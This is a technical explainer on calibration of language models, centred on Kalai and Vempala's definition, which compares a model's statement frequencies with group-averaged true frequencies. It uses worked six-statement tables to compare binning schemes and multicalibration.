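# Calibration of language models as matching average true probability within groups of similar predictions

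## What calibration asks, and what a language model's probabilities are about

A forecaster's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the predicted events happen. For example, of the events given a 30 percent chance, about 30 percent occur. The idea comes from statistics and weather forecasting. Researchers now apply it to language models, the programs behind chatbots, because these models work by assigning probabilities to text.

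Much of this research checks whether a model's confidence in an answer matches how often the answer is right. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) instead defined calibration for a model that generates text without being asked a question. Their definition compares how often the model generates a statement with how often the statement occurs in the kind of text the model learned from. It compares averages over groups of statements to which the model gives about the same probability, so a model can be calibrated and still have the frequency of every single statement wrong. Kalai and Vempala proved that a model that meets even this weak requirement must, under certain assumptions, generate falsehoods at no less than a certain rate.

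### The weather forecaster

The standard picture of calibration dates from 1982, when *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, by the statistician A. P. Dawid, described a forecaster who announces a chance of rain every day for a very long time. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days when the announced chance is close to 30 percent, and the same holds for every other announced chance. On a plot of the observed shares of rainy days against the announced chances, a well-calibrated forecaster's points lie along the diagonal.

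This test cannot be applied to a single day's forecast. Dawid saw this as an advantage, because he doubted that anyone could say what the "true" probability of rain on a given Tuesday is, and the test needs only forecasts and a record of the weather.

The test is also easy to pass. Suppose it rains in some town on 300 of every 1,000 days, and a forecaster announces a 30 percent chance of rain every morning. All the days fall into one group, and the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. But the forecast never changes, so anyone who already knows how often it rains there learns nothing from it. Now suppose a colleague with a barometer announces 90 percent on 250 of those days and 10 percent on the other 750. It rains on 225 of the 90 percent days and 75 of the 10 percent days. The colleague is also perfectly calibrated, and people can use these forecasts to plan.

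A common score for accuracy, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, shows the difference. Rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, and lower scores are better. The constant forecaster scores 0.21 and the colleague with the barometer 0.09. A forecaster can also be accurate without being calibrated. Someone who announces 60 percent before every wet day and 40 percent before every dry one is badly miscalibrated, because it rains on all of the 60 percent days and none of the 40 percent days. Yet they score 0.16, which is better than the perfectly calibrated constant forecaster. Dawid used the constant forecaster to argue that calibration does not suffice for good forecasts, though people had often treated it as a "minimal desirable property". Kalai and Vempala repeat the example for the same reason.

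### From texts to statements

To apply the test to a language model, we need to know what its probabilities are about. A language model is first of all a probability distribution over texts. It gives every possible string of characters a probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. In practice, the model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens so far, and the probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, work this out for a tiny model built from questions that people put to a restaurant guide in Berkeley. "I" opens a sentence with probability 0.25, "want" comes next with 0.33, "English" with 0.0011, "food" with 0.5, and the sentence then ends with 0.68. The probability of "I want English food" is the product of these, about 0.000031.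 A program generates text by drawing one token after another according to the same probabilities, so prediction and generation use the same distribution.

The probability of an exact string of words is seldom of much interest, because the same thing can be said in many ways. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates this with the question of what the capital of France is. A model might answer "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The first two answers mean the same thing, so that meaning has probability 0.9, even though the probabilities of the three separate strings suggest considerable doubt.

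Kalai and Vempala do this addition for everything a model might write. They assume that each text expresses at most one statement (their word is "factoid"), and they set aside a special empty statement for texts that express none. The probability of a statement y under the model is then

g(y) = the sum of the model's probabilities for all texts that express y.

This g is the model distribution: how often the model generates each statement, whatever the wording.

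Nobody can list all the texts that express a statement, so in practice g has to be estimated from samples. Kuhn and colleagues sample several answers from a model and group two together if a smaller language model judges that each implies the other. When they checked this judge by hand on 300 answers, it was right about 93 percent of the time on one set of questions and 95.5 percent on another. But short factual answers are the easy case. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, ask which outcome of a coin toss the string "probably heads" should count towards, and point out that realistic texts mention many events at once. Statements also overlap. In Kalai and Vempala's example, if a woman had a tuna sandwich at a place called Salumeria last Tuesday, then the different statement that she has eaten at Salumeria at some time is also true. They admit that their list of separate statements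 is an idealisation, and that the sum over wordings is intractable for many models.

Adding up real text in the same way gives the true distribution, p. In the body of language the training data come from, p(y) is the share of texts that express y. The training data are a sample of that language, so p(y) can be above zero even if no training text expresses y.

The word "true" in "true distribution" invites a misunderstanding. It means that p is the real frequency of statements in text, and p(y) is not the chance that y is true. Suppose the woman did eat that sandwich, and one text in ten million reports it. The statement is then certainly true, and its p is one in ten million. Most true statements are like this, since hardly anyone ever writes them down. What people do write down is also a skewed selection. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas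 as green, presumably because writers seldom bother to mention that a banana is yellow. Kalai and Vempala simplify matters by assuming that the training text contains no falsehoods, so that in their setting a false statement has a p of exactly zero. Even there, the size of p above zero reflects only how much people write about something. (How p relates to the chance that an answer is correct needs a section of its own.)

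Dawid's test applies to p and g almost unchanged. Statements replace days, and g(y) replaces the announced chance of rain. The difference is that each statement already has its own frequency, p(y), whereas a single day is either wet or dry, and a frequency of rain exists only for a group of days. The test therefore averages p within each group. If a model generates each of a thousand statements with probability one in a million, calibration requires that their frequencies in real text average one in a million, though some may appear ten times as often as that and others never.

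### Why count statements and not tokens

Language models get their probabilities from training, which usually has two stages. In pretraining, developers fit a model to a very large collection of text to produce a base model. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to real text, which is lower when the model assigns that text higher probability. Post-training is any training that follows. It often uses reinforcement learning, which shapes how the model responds by rewarding some answers over others.

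One way to check calibration is token by token. Among all the occasions on which the model gave some next token a 30 percent chance, that token should have followed 30 percent of the time. Although the cross-entropy of a text is the sum of the cross-entropies of its tokens, Kalai and Vempala reject this check as insufficient because an old kind of language model passes it.

A trigram model predicts each word from the two words before it, using probabilities it gets by counting. Jurafsky and Martin show the counts for a simpler model that looks back only one word. In their restaurant questions, "want" occurs 927 times and "to" follows it 608 times, so the model gives "to" a probability of 0.66 after "want". A trigram model does the same for each pair of preceding words. These probabilities are almost certain to be calibrated on the text that supplied the counts, because each one is the fraction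 of times the word followed that pair. On new text of the same kind, the match is looser but should still be good for common pairs.

These models can still write nonsense. Jurafsky and Martin used a trigram model built on 40 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* to generate a sentence that ends "the rates of interest stores as Mexico and Brazil on market conditions". Each word plausibly follows the two before it, but the whole means nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example small enough to calculate. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end in "her mind", and the same sentence beginning with "He" should end in "his mind". A trigram model predicts from only the previous two words, which are "out of" in both cases, so it must give "her" the same probability q in both. If the two beginnings are equally common and these are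 the only two endings, the model is wrong with probability 1 − q after "She" and q after "He", which averages to one half whatever q is. At q = 0.5 the model is also perfectly calibrated by token, because it gives "her" a 50 percent chance after "out of" and "her" is the next word half the time.

The trigram model is not calibrated when we count by statements. Most of its output expresses nothing, so its g puts most of its probability on the empty statement, far more than that statement's share of real text. A model has to write coherently before it can make a false statement. Kalai and Vempala observe that trigram models had no great problem with hallucination (plausible falsehoods) because they mostly produced gibberish.

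Conversely, suppose a model expresses every statement with exactly the right frequency but always uses the same wording for each one. Its g equals p, so it is calibrated over statements, but its token probabilities are badly off wherever a human writer would have varied the phrasing.

Modern models use far more than two words of context, but Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found that in one respect the gap between good tokens and good texts has barely narrowed. They compared a model's cross-entropy on human text with its entropy, which is the same average taken over text the model itself generates. The two should be equal. In base models with up to about 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the average per token stays roughly level through a human text but rises as the model's own text gets longer. The likely cause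 is that a model learns to continue human text and then has to continue its own, so one odd token makes the next more likely to be odd. Calibration improved with size faster for computer code than for prose, where, at the typical rate of improvement, cutting the error to a tenth would take about ten billion times as much training data. These results show that good next-token prediction on human text does not guarantee good whole generated texts. They do not show how far any of these models is from being calibrated over statements, because Kalai and Vempala's notion of calibration is different.

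Calibration is better over short answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters questions, sampled many answers to each, and used another model to reduce every answer to its meaning. They took the share of the most common meaning as the model's confidence and compared it with how often that meaning was correct. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated, although they had not been trained for calibration over meanings. Post-trained models and base models that reasoned step by step before answering were not reliably calibrated. The experiment compared confidence with correctness rather than frequency in text, but it makes it plausible that training on tokens can produce calibration at the level of meaning, at least for short answers.

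### Measuring the gap between two distributions

If p and g differ, there has to be some way to express by how much. Kalai and Vempala use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

distance between p and g = ½ × the sum over all statements y of |p(y) − g(y)|.

Take a world with only three statements, A, B and C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
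| g | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0, and half their sum is 0.1. We halve the sum because if g gives too much probability to some statements, it gives equally too little to others, so the full sum counts the discrepancy twice. The result is the amount of probability we would have to move to turn g into p, here 0.1 from B to A. It is 0 when the distributions are equal and 1 when no statement has positive probability under both.

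This distance is also the largest difference between the probabilities that p and g assign to any set of statements, so the difference on any one set is a lower bound on the distance. Suppose 95 percent of a trigram model's texts express nothing, compared with 20 percent of human texts. The two distributions then differ by 0.75 on the empty statement alone, so the distance between them is at least 0.75. To measure miscalibration, Kalai and Vempala first replace each p(y) with the average over its group, then measure the distance from g to the result rather than to p itself.

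## The definition of a calibrated generative model

The true distribution p has a separate frequency for every statement, which is more detail than a model could learn from any realistic amount of text. Kalai and Vempala therefore compare the model with a coarser version of p.

To blur p, take all the statements that texts can express, a set they assume to be finite, and sort them into groups so that each statement belongs to exactly one group. Within each group, add up the frequencies and share the total equally among the members. The result is a coarsening of p. If statement y is in group B, and B has |B| members with a total frequency of p(B), then

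coarsened p(y) = p(B) / |B|.

Under Kalai and Vempala's Definition 1, g is calibrated to p if it equals a coarsening of p for some grouping of the statements. A coarsening moves probability only between members of the same group, so each group keeps its total and the result is still a probability distribution.

### A calibrated model that is wrong about most statements

Suppose there are only six statements, with these frequencies in real text and in a model's output:

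| Statement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| g | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

We call this the two-level model because it assigns only two probabilities, 0.3 to each of statements 1 and 2 and 0.1 to each of the other four. The frequencies in the first group add up to 0.6, an average of 0.3, and those in the second add up to 0.4, an average of 0.1. These averages equal the values of g in each group, so the model is calibrated.

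Yet the model generates four of the six statements with the wrong frequency. It generates statements 1 and 3 too seldom and statements 2 and 6 too often, each by 0.1, so the total variation distance from g to p is half of 0.4, or 0.2. Statement 6 never occurs in real text, but the model generates it 10 percent of the time. In Kalai and Vempala's setting, every true statement has some chance of appearing in text, so statement 6 is false.

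The definition allows any grouping, and there are 203 ways to sort even six statements into groups. But we need to check only one, the grouping that puts two statements together exactly when g gives them the same probability. Suppose that averaging p within each group of some other grouping gives g. If we merge all the groups with the same average, that average does not change, and the result is the grouping by equal values of g. In the example, we could have put statements 3 and 6 together and left 4 and 5 on their own. Each of these three groups averages 0.1, and merging them gives the original group of four.

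This leads to an equivalent condition that is easier to use. A model is calibrated if, for every probability z that it gives to some statement,

the average of p(y) over the statements with g(y) = z is z.

Multiplying both sides by the number of statements in the group turns the averages into totals, so p(B) = g(B) for each of g's groups. This means each group as a whole is as common in real text as in the model's output. For the two-level model, the pair makes up 60 percent of both, and the group of four makes up the other 40 percent.

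The same idea exists for predictors of yes-or-no outcomes, such as rain. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, prove that such a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when the inputs can be grouped so that each prediction is the average outcome in its group. They weight each input by how often it occurs, whereas a coarsening weights every statement in a group equally. For g's own groups the two averages agree, because the model generates all members of a group equally often.

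### Measuring how far a model is from calibration

If a model is not calibrated, Kalai and Vempala compare g with the coarsening of p over g's own groups, and take the total variation distance between them:

miscalibration = ½ × the sum over all statements y of | p(B)/|B| − g(y) |, where B is the group that contains y.

This is the unbinned version, in which each group contains only statements with exactly equal probability and there can be any number of groups. It is zero exactly when g is calibrated. The formula in Kalai and Vempala's paper mistakenly divides by B instead of the size of B. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) gives the correct formula.

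Now take a second model of the same six statements, which uses four levels of probability:

| Statement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| p averaged over g's groups | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| g | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Statements 1 and 2 are each in their own group, 3 and 4 form a pair, and so do 5 and 6. The last two rows differ by 0.1 on statement 1 and by 0.05 on each of statements 3 and 4, so the miscalibration is half the total difference of 0.2, or 0.1. The distance from g to p itself is 0.15.

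By that distance, the four-level model is better, since the two-level model is 0.2 away from p. The four-level model also generates the sixth statement only half as often as the two-level model does. But it is miscalibrated, while the two-level model is calibrated. The forecaster who announces 60 percent before every wet day and 40 percent before every dry one likewise has good accuracy but bad calibration.

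The miscalibration also has a simpler form. Since g is constant within a group, we can compare the totals directly:

miscalibration = ½ × the sum over g's groups of |p(B) − g(B)|.

For the four-level model, the group totals are 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 under p, and 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 under g. The differences are 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0, which again gives 0.1.

In this form, calibration can also be understood through a guessing game. Someone draws a statement from either real text or the model's output, and tells a judge only the probability that g gives it. Miscalibration measures how well the best possible judge could tell which source it came from. With the two-level model, the judge hears "0.3" 60 percent of the time and "0.1" 40 percent of the time for either source, and so can only guess. With the four-level model, the judge hears "0.5" for 50 percent of the model's statements but only 40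 percent of real ones, which helps slightly. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), a survey of calibration for yes-or-no predictors, interprets miscalibration in the same way. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a predicted probability and the observed frequency. The survey shows that ECE is also the total variation distance between the real pairs of prediction and outcome and the pairs we would see if every prediction were the true probability.

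### Matching groups and matching statements

If g(y) = p(y) for every statement y, then g also matches the average of p in every group. Each statement in the group with g(y) = z has p(y) = z, so the average of p in that group is z. The converse is false, because the two-level model matches the average of p in both of its groups but is wrong about four statements.

The miscalibration is also never larger than the distance from g to p. Before halving, a group B contributes |p(B) − g(B)| to the miscalibration. This is the absolute value of the sum of p(y) − g(y) over the members of the group. The absolute value of a sum is never more than the sum of the absolute values, which is what the same group contributes to the distance. Adding up the groups and halving gives

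miscalibration ≤ distance from g to p.

The distance is larger than the miscalibration when errors cancel within a group. The four-level model's probability is 0.05 too low for statement 5 and 0.05 too high for statement 6. These errors add 0.05 to the distance and nothing to the miscalibration, so the distance is 0.15 and the miscalibration is 0.1. If all the errors within each group go in the same direction, none cancel and the two numbers are equal.

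Coarsening p with either the smallest or the largest possible groups gives a calibrated model. If every statement has its own group, no averaging happens and the coarsening is p, so g = p is calibrated. If all the statements are in one group, the coarsening gives them equal probability, so the uniform distribution is also calibrated, whatever p is. Gupta et al. and Gopalan and Hu make the same point about yes-or-no predictors, where predicting the true probability of each outcome and always predicting the overall average are both perfectly calibrated.

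The table compares these models with the others. It includes their cross-entropy over the six statements in bits, where lower is better.

| Model | Miscalibration | Distance from p | Cross-entropy | Share of output that is statement 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = p | 0 | 0 | 2.12 | 0% |
| Two-level | 0 | 0.2 | 2.37 | 10% |
| Uniform | 0 | 0.3 | 2.58 | 17% |
| Four-level | 0.1 | 0.15 | 2.29 | 5% |

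The first three models are all calibrated, though one is perfect and another has learned nothing about p. Their cross-entropies differ, and the miscalibrated four-level model has a lower cross-entropy than two of them.

Das and Srivastava (2026) observe in *Innovation* that a calibrated model must give some probability to every statement that occurs in real text. If a statement occurs, the total probability for its group is above zero, so an equal share of that total is also above zero. A model that only repeats its training data is therefore miscalibrated if real text contains any statement that the training data lack. A calibrated model can also give probability to statements that never occur in real text, as the sixth statement shows.

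A model whose errors cancel overall may also be badly wrong about a whole subject. Suppose statements 1 and 3 are about sport, 2 and 6 are about medicine, and the other two are about something else. Sport then makes up 60 percent of real text but 40 percent of the two-level model's output, while medicine makes up 20 percent of real text but 40 percent of the output. The model is still perfectly calibrated. Gopalan and Hu describe the same problem in a predictor of disease that is calibrated over the whole population but not for the few patients with a certain medical history. Multicalibration addresses this with a stronger requirement, calibration within each of many chosen subgroups. Kalai and Vempala's definition does not require this.

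### The weakness depends on ties

A calibrated model g can differ from p only on statements that have the same probability under g as other statements. If g gives every statement a different probability, each group contains a single statement y, and the average of p over that group is p(y). Calibration then requires g(y) = p(y) for every y, so g must be p itself. For any other model without ties, the miscalibration equals its distance from p.

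As a result, a tiny change to a model can have a large effect. Suppose we alter the two-level model slightly so that no two statements tie:

| Statement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| g | 0.301 | 0.299 | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.099 | 0.098 |

This moves only 0.004 of the model's probability, and nobody reading its output would notice. The cross-entropy falls only from 2.37 bits to 2.36, but the miscalibration rises from 0 to 0.198.

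The expected calibration error for yes-or-no predictors behaves the same way. Gopalan and Hu give an example with two equally common cases, one in which the event never happens and one in which it always does. A predictor that gives a probability of one half for both is perfectly calibrated. If it instead gives slightly less than one half for the first case and slightly more for the second, its predictions improve slightly, but its calibration error rises from 0 to almost one half. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives an example with a continuous range of inputs, where the event happens only in the middle half of the range. A constant prediction of one half is again calibrated, and giving it a very slight slope, so that every input gets a different prediction, raises the error to one half.

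*How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) proves that, with finitely many inputs, these jumps in calibration error can happen only at predictors that give the same probability to several inputs. A predictor picked at random would have no such ties. Exact ties between statements should be rare in real language models too, because a model's probability for a statement is a sum of products of many computed numbers. For a model without ties, unbinned miscalibration is at least as strong a test as the plain distance between g and p.

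In practice, then, calibration is a weaker standard than matching every statement's true probability only if we also pool statements with similar probabilities. Kalai and Vempala's informal description already does this by referring to statements that the model generates with probability approximately z, and they later define versions of miscalibration with wider groups. Gopalan and Hu describe another remedy for yes-or-no predictors, called smooth calibration error. It leaves the predictions unchanged but compares them with the outcomes only through functions that change gradually with the prediction, so a test can no longer separate two almost equal predictions. In their two-case example, the smooth error stays close to zero after the small change.

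### Why Kalai and Vempala chose a weaker standard

They give two reasons. One is that calibration keeps probabilities interpretable. Suppose we know only that a calibrated model generates a statement with probability one in a million. Statements with this probability have an average frequency of one in a million in real text, so that is also our best estimate for this one. The estimate may be wrong for this statement, as it would be for the sixth statement in the example, but it is correct on average over the group.

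Gopalan and Hu make this precise for predictions that people act on. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one has a loss of 0.9. Someone who knows the true chance of rain should carry the umbrella whenever that chance is at least 10 percent. Someone who has only a forecast should follow the same rule if the forecaster is calibrated, even if the forecasts are far from the true chances. They prove that this holds for any decision and any losses, if people decide from the forecast alone, and that only calibrated forecasts have this property. The guarantee doesn't cover how good the results will be, since the constant forecaster's predictions also satisfy it. For g, the corresponding guarantee is about how often people write a statement, not whether it is true.

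The other reason is that a model can be calibrated, or nearly so, without anyone knowing p. Kalai and Vempala note that a perfectly accurate predictor may be impossible to learn, and Kalai and colleagues write that a base model equal to the true distribution would need "prohibitively large training data". The uniform distribution requires no data and has zero miscalibration. Kalai and Vempala contrast miscalibration with the KL divergence, which is the amount by which a model's cross-entropy exceeds the lowest possible value. Nobody can expect to bring the KL divergence close to zero, and in the example the uniform model's is 0.46 bits.

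The uniform model is an extreme case, but Kalai and Vempala also construct a nearly calibrated model that does use the training data. It works in four steps:

1. List the statements that appear in the training data.
2. Calculate the monofact rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. This is a standard estimate of the missing mass, which is the total frequency in real text of all the statements absent from the training data.
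3. Give the absent statements a total probability equal to the monofact rate, shared equally among them.
4. Share the remaining probability equally among the statements on the list.

If a fifth of the training examples contain a fact found nowhere else in the data, the model draws a fifth of its output at random from statements absent from the data and the rest at random from statements in the data. Its statements fall into at most two groups, so its miscalibration is at most the error in the estimate of the missing mass. Kalai and Vempala show that, with n training examples, this error is at most 3√(ln(4/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million examples and 99 percent confidence, the bound is about 0.007.

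This model is useless in practice because it generates the most common statement in the training data no more often than the rarest. Kalai and Vempala say that it is not a good language model. But it shows how little information about p calibration requires. To match p on every statement, a learner would have to estimate an enormous number of frequencies, most of them for statements that appear once or never in the data. For this model, the learner has to estimate only one number, and every training example contributes to the estimate.

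Results for yes-or-no predictors also suggest that calibration is easy to achieve only when many cases share a prediction. Gupta and colleagues studied methods that use fresh data to adjust a predictor's values after training. Some of these methods apply a smooth curve with a few adjustable settings, so the adjusted values can still fall anywhere in a continuous interval. They prove that such methods cannot guarantee good calibration for every possible source of data, even with unlimited data. Methods that sort the inputs into a limited number of bins and give each bin a single prediction can guarantee it, because each bin collects enough outcomes for a reliable average. With finitely many statements the problem is less absolute, but there is a similar trade-off, because larger groups make the averages easier to learn but reveal less about each statement.

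Calibration is a poor test of a model's quality, because even the uniform distribution is calibrated. But Kalai and Vempala's theorem about falsehoods applies to all calibrated models, so it covers more models if calibration is easy to satisfy.

### The difficulty of measuring it

Some calibrated models are easy to construct, but it is hard to check whether a given model is calibrated. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their notion of calibration is "computationally intractable to evaluate for many models". One obstacle is computing g(y), which requires a sum over every possible wording. Another is that the formula contains p, which Miao and Kearns point out is often unobserved in real applications.

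The unbinned version also needs a lot of data. For yes-or-no predictors, Gopalan and Hu report that the number of samples needed to estimate the unbinned calibration error can grow with the square root of the number of possible inputs. With a trillion possible inputs, that would mean on the order of a million samples, and people could write far more than a trillion statements.

Researchers therefore have to estimate miscalibration indirectly or work with simpler quantities. Das and Srivastava base their results on the share of a model's output that does not appear in its training data, partly because anyone with the training data can measure it directly. Kalai and Vempala expected experiments on miscalibration itself to be easier in artificial settings where each fact has one standard wording. Miao and Kearns later built such a setting and chose p themselves, which let them calculate miscalibration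 from its definition.

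## How the groups are chosen

Real models almost never give two statements exactly the same probability, so a usable measure has to group statements with similar probabilities. Kalai and Vempala describe two ways to divide statements into these groups, or bins, and two ways to score a model using them. Some combinations produce misleading scores, either rating a perfect model poorly or giving a poor model a perfect score.

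### Adaptive bins and log-width bins

Their main definition (Definition 2) uses b adaptive bins, each with roughly the same share of the model's output. To form the bins, they list the statements in order of g, least likely first, and keep a running total of g. The first bin ends with the statement that takes the total past 1/b, the next with the one that takes it past 2/b, and so on. Statements with equal g always go in the same bin. They then average p within each bin and take the total variation distance between the averaged p and g, as in the unbinned version.

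The two-level model with its ties broken had an unbinned miscalibration of 0.198. With b = 3, its running total passes one third at statement 3 and two thirds at statement 2, so statements 3 to 6 share a bin and statements 1 and 2 each have their own.

| Statement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| g | 0.301 | 0.299 | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.099 | 0.098 |
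| p averaged over three adaptive bins | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| p averaged over log-width bins (ε = 0.5) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The score falls to 0.102. Pooling the four rarer statements removes nearly all of their error, but statements 1 and 2 are still in separate groups, and each is off by 0.099.

The last row uses the alternative from Kalai and Vempala's appendix, bins of equal width in log probability. For a chosen ε between 0 and 1, the bin boundaries are 1, 1 − ε, (1 − ε)² and so on, and statements that the model never generates get a separate bin. With ε = 0.5 the boundaries are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, so no statement in a bin is twice as likely as another. Ordinary equal-width bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, would be useless for a real model because practically every statement would fall in the lowest one. In the example, statements 1 and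 2 now share a bin, as do the other four, and the score drops to 0.004, which seems about right for a model so close to a calibrated one.

The other way to score a model is to compare only the totals in each bin. Kalai and Vempala call this the generative calibration error (Definition 8):

generative calibration error = ½ × the sum over log-width bins of |p(B) − g(B)|.

For groups of exactly equal g, this equals the miscalibration. With wider bins the two can differ, because g can vary within a bin. In the example, p and g both have totals of 0.6 and 0.4, so the generative calibration error is 0.

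Lemma 7 in their paper limits the difference. If we call the score from averaging p over the log-width bins the averaged score, then

averaged score − ε ≤ generative calibration error ≤ averaged score.

The upper limit holds because opposite errors within a bin cancel when we add them up. The generative calibration error is the distance between the bin averages of p and the bin averages of g. Each g(y) is at least 1 − ε times the average of its bin, so replacing g with its bin averages moves at most ε of the probability, which gives the lower limit. This limit is weak at ε = 0.5, but at ε = 0.01 the two scores differ by at most 0.01.

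### How a perfect model scores

Here are the scores for all five models of the six statements, with ε = 0.5 in the last two columns:

| Model | Unbinned | One adaptive bin | Three adaptive bins | Log-width bins, averaged | Generative calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = p | 0 | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-level | 0 | 0.267 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-level, ties broken | 0.198 | 0.267 | 0.102 | 0.004 | 0 |
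| Four-level | 0.1 | 0.367 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one adaptive bin, averaging p gives the uniform distribution whatever p is, so the score is the distance from g to the uniform distribution, as Kalai and Vempala point out. The perfect model scores 0.3, and the model that has learned nothing scores 0. Three bins are still too few for the perfect model. It scores 0.16 because its statements 2 to 6 share a bin even though their probabilities range from 0 to 0.2. The two-level model, which is wrong about four statements, scores 0 with three bins.

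If g is calibrated, p and g have the same total in every bin, so they have the same bin averages. The averaged score is then the distance from g to its own bin averages, which depends on how uneven g is inside the bins, not on error. Log-width bins keep this distance below ε. Adaptive bins don't limit it, because one statement in a bin may be a thousand times as likely as another in the same bin.

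With adaptive binning, g is calibrated whenever its miscalibration is 0, because it then equals a coarsening of p, which is calibrated by definition. But a calibrated g can have a nonzero score, since g = p is calibrated and scores 0.3 with one bin. This contradicts Kalai and Vempala's remark that adaptive binning has the "nice property" that the miscalibration is 0 if and only if g is calibrated.

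The remark becomes almost right with enough bins. They state that the adaptive score equals the unbinned one once 1/b is no larger than the smallest positive probability in g. Read literally, the definition also requires g to give every statement some probability for the scores to be equal, because the lowest bin starts at zero and so pools statements the model never generates with the least likely ones that it does. The perfect model never generates statement 6, so it still scores 0.067 with ten bins or with a million. This exception should seldom matter, because language models commonly give every string some probability. The condition on b matters more. If the rarest statement has a probability of one in a billion, it takes a billion bins to guarantee that the two scores agree, and the adaptive score then has the same trouble with ties as the unbinned one.

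The generative calibration error is 0 for every calibrated model, including the perfect model g = p, at any bin width. Each bin B consists of whole groups with equal g, so p(B) = g(B). But a model can also score 0 without being calibrated. At ε = 1, all statements are in one bin and both totals are 1, so every model scores 0. A generative calibration error above 0 therefore proves that a model is not calibrated. An averaged score of 0 proves that a model is calibrated, but a calibrated model can also have an averaged score above 0.

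### From one total to every statement

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, restate the definition of calibration for a given grouping and note that finer groups make the requirement stricter. If all statements are in one group, a constant g is calibrated as long as it equals the average of p. As the groups get finer, g has to get closer to p on every statement.

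This needs a qualification. In their definition, as in Kalai and Vempala's, g must equal the average of p in each group. With a single group, only the uniform distribution satisfies this, and a perfect model usually fails. A coarse grouping is then a different requirement, and not an easier one. We get a true scale from weak to strict if we compare totals instead, because a model that matches p on small groups also matches it on any larger groups made by merging them:

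1. One group. Both totals are 1, so every model passes.
2. A few bins of similar g.
3. One group for each exact value of g, which is calibration in the original sense.
4. Groups defined by both the value of g and the topic.
5. One group for each statement, which means g = p.

The two-level model passes the first three steps. With its ties broken it passes step 2 (at ε = 0.5) and fails step 3.

### Groups defined by topic

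The fourth step is a form of multicalibration, which requires calibration within each of several chosen groups. The groups may overlap, as medical and biology questions do.

The two-level model shows how much splitting the groups by topic adds. Of the two statements with g = 0.3, the one about sport has a p of 0.4 and the one about medicine 0.2. Among the statements with g = 0.1, sport has 0.2, medicine 0 and the rest 0.1. The model is calibrated when statements are grouped by probability alone, but not when those groups are split by topic. Half the sum of the gaps over the five smaller groups is 0.2, which is the model's full distance from p. Kalai and Vempala allow for something similar in one extension of their results, where each type of fact, such as article references or social media posts, has its own miscalibration.

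Errors can also cancel within a topic. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) studied predictors that estimate whether a language model's answer is correct. They had already calibrated one predictor by topic. Among the computer security answers to which it gave a confidence of 70 to 80 percent, the average confidence was 76.1 percent and 74.7 percent of the answers were correct. But accuracy was 50.0 percent when the model had considered several plausible options in its written reasoning and 90.6 percent when it had not, while the average confidence was about 76 percent in both cases. These figures imply that the model had considered several options in roughly two in five of the answers.

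When Fedorova and colleagues added groups based on the reasoning to the groups based on topic, the average squared error fell by a further 4.5 to 15.0 percent on four sets of questions. They also prove that, for the usual step-by-step correction methods, extra groups can reduce the error only if they reveal mistakes that the existing groups miss. If every case is its own group, the predictor has to give the true probability for each, as the last step of our scale (g = p) requires.

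Someone also has to decide which groups matter. *MCGrad*, a 2025 paper on multicalibration in large web applications, describes this as a practical obstacle because earlier methods needed a yes-or-no question to define each group, such as whether a user is an adult in the US, and became slow with many groups. Its method instead takes a list of features and searches for groups whose predictions are miscalibrated. It improved the expected calibration error (ECE) for 86.0 percent of more than 120 models in production use or development on an internal platform.

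### Tests of limited size

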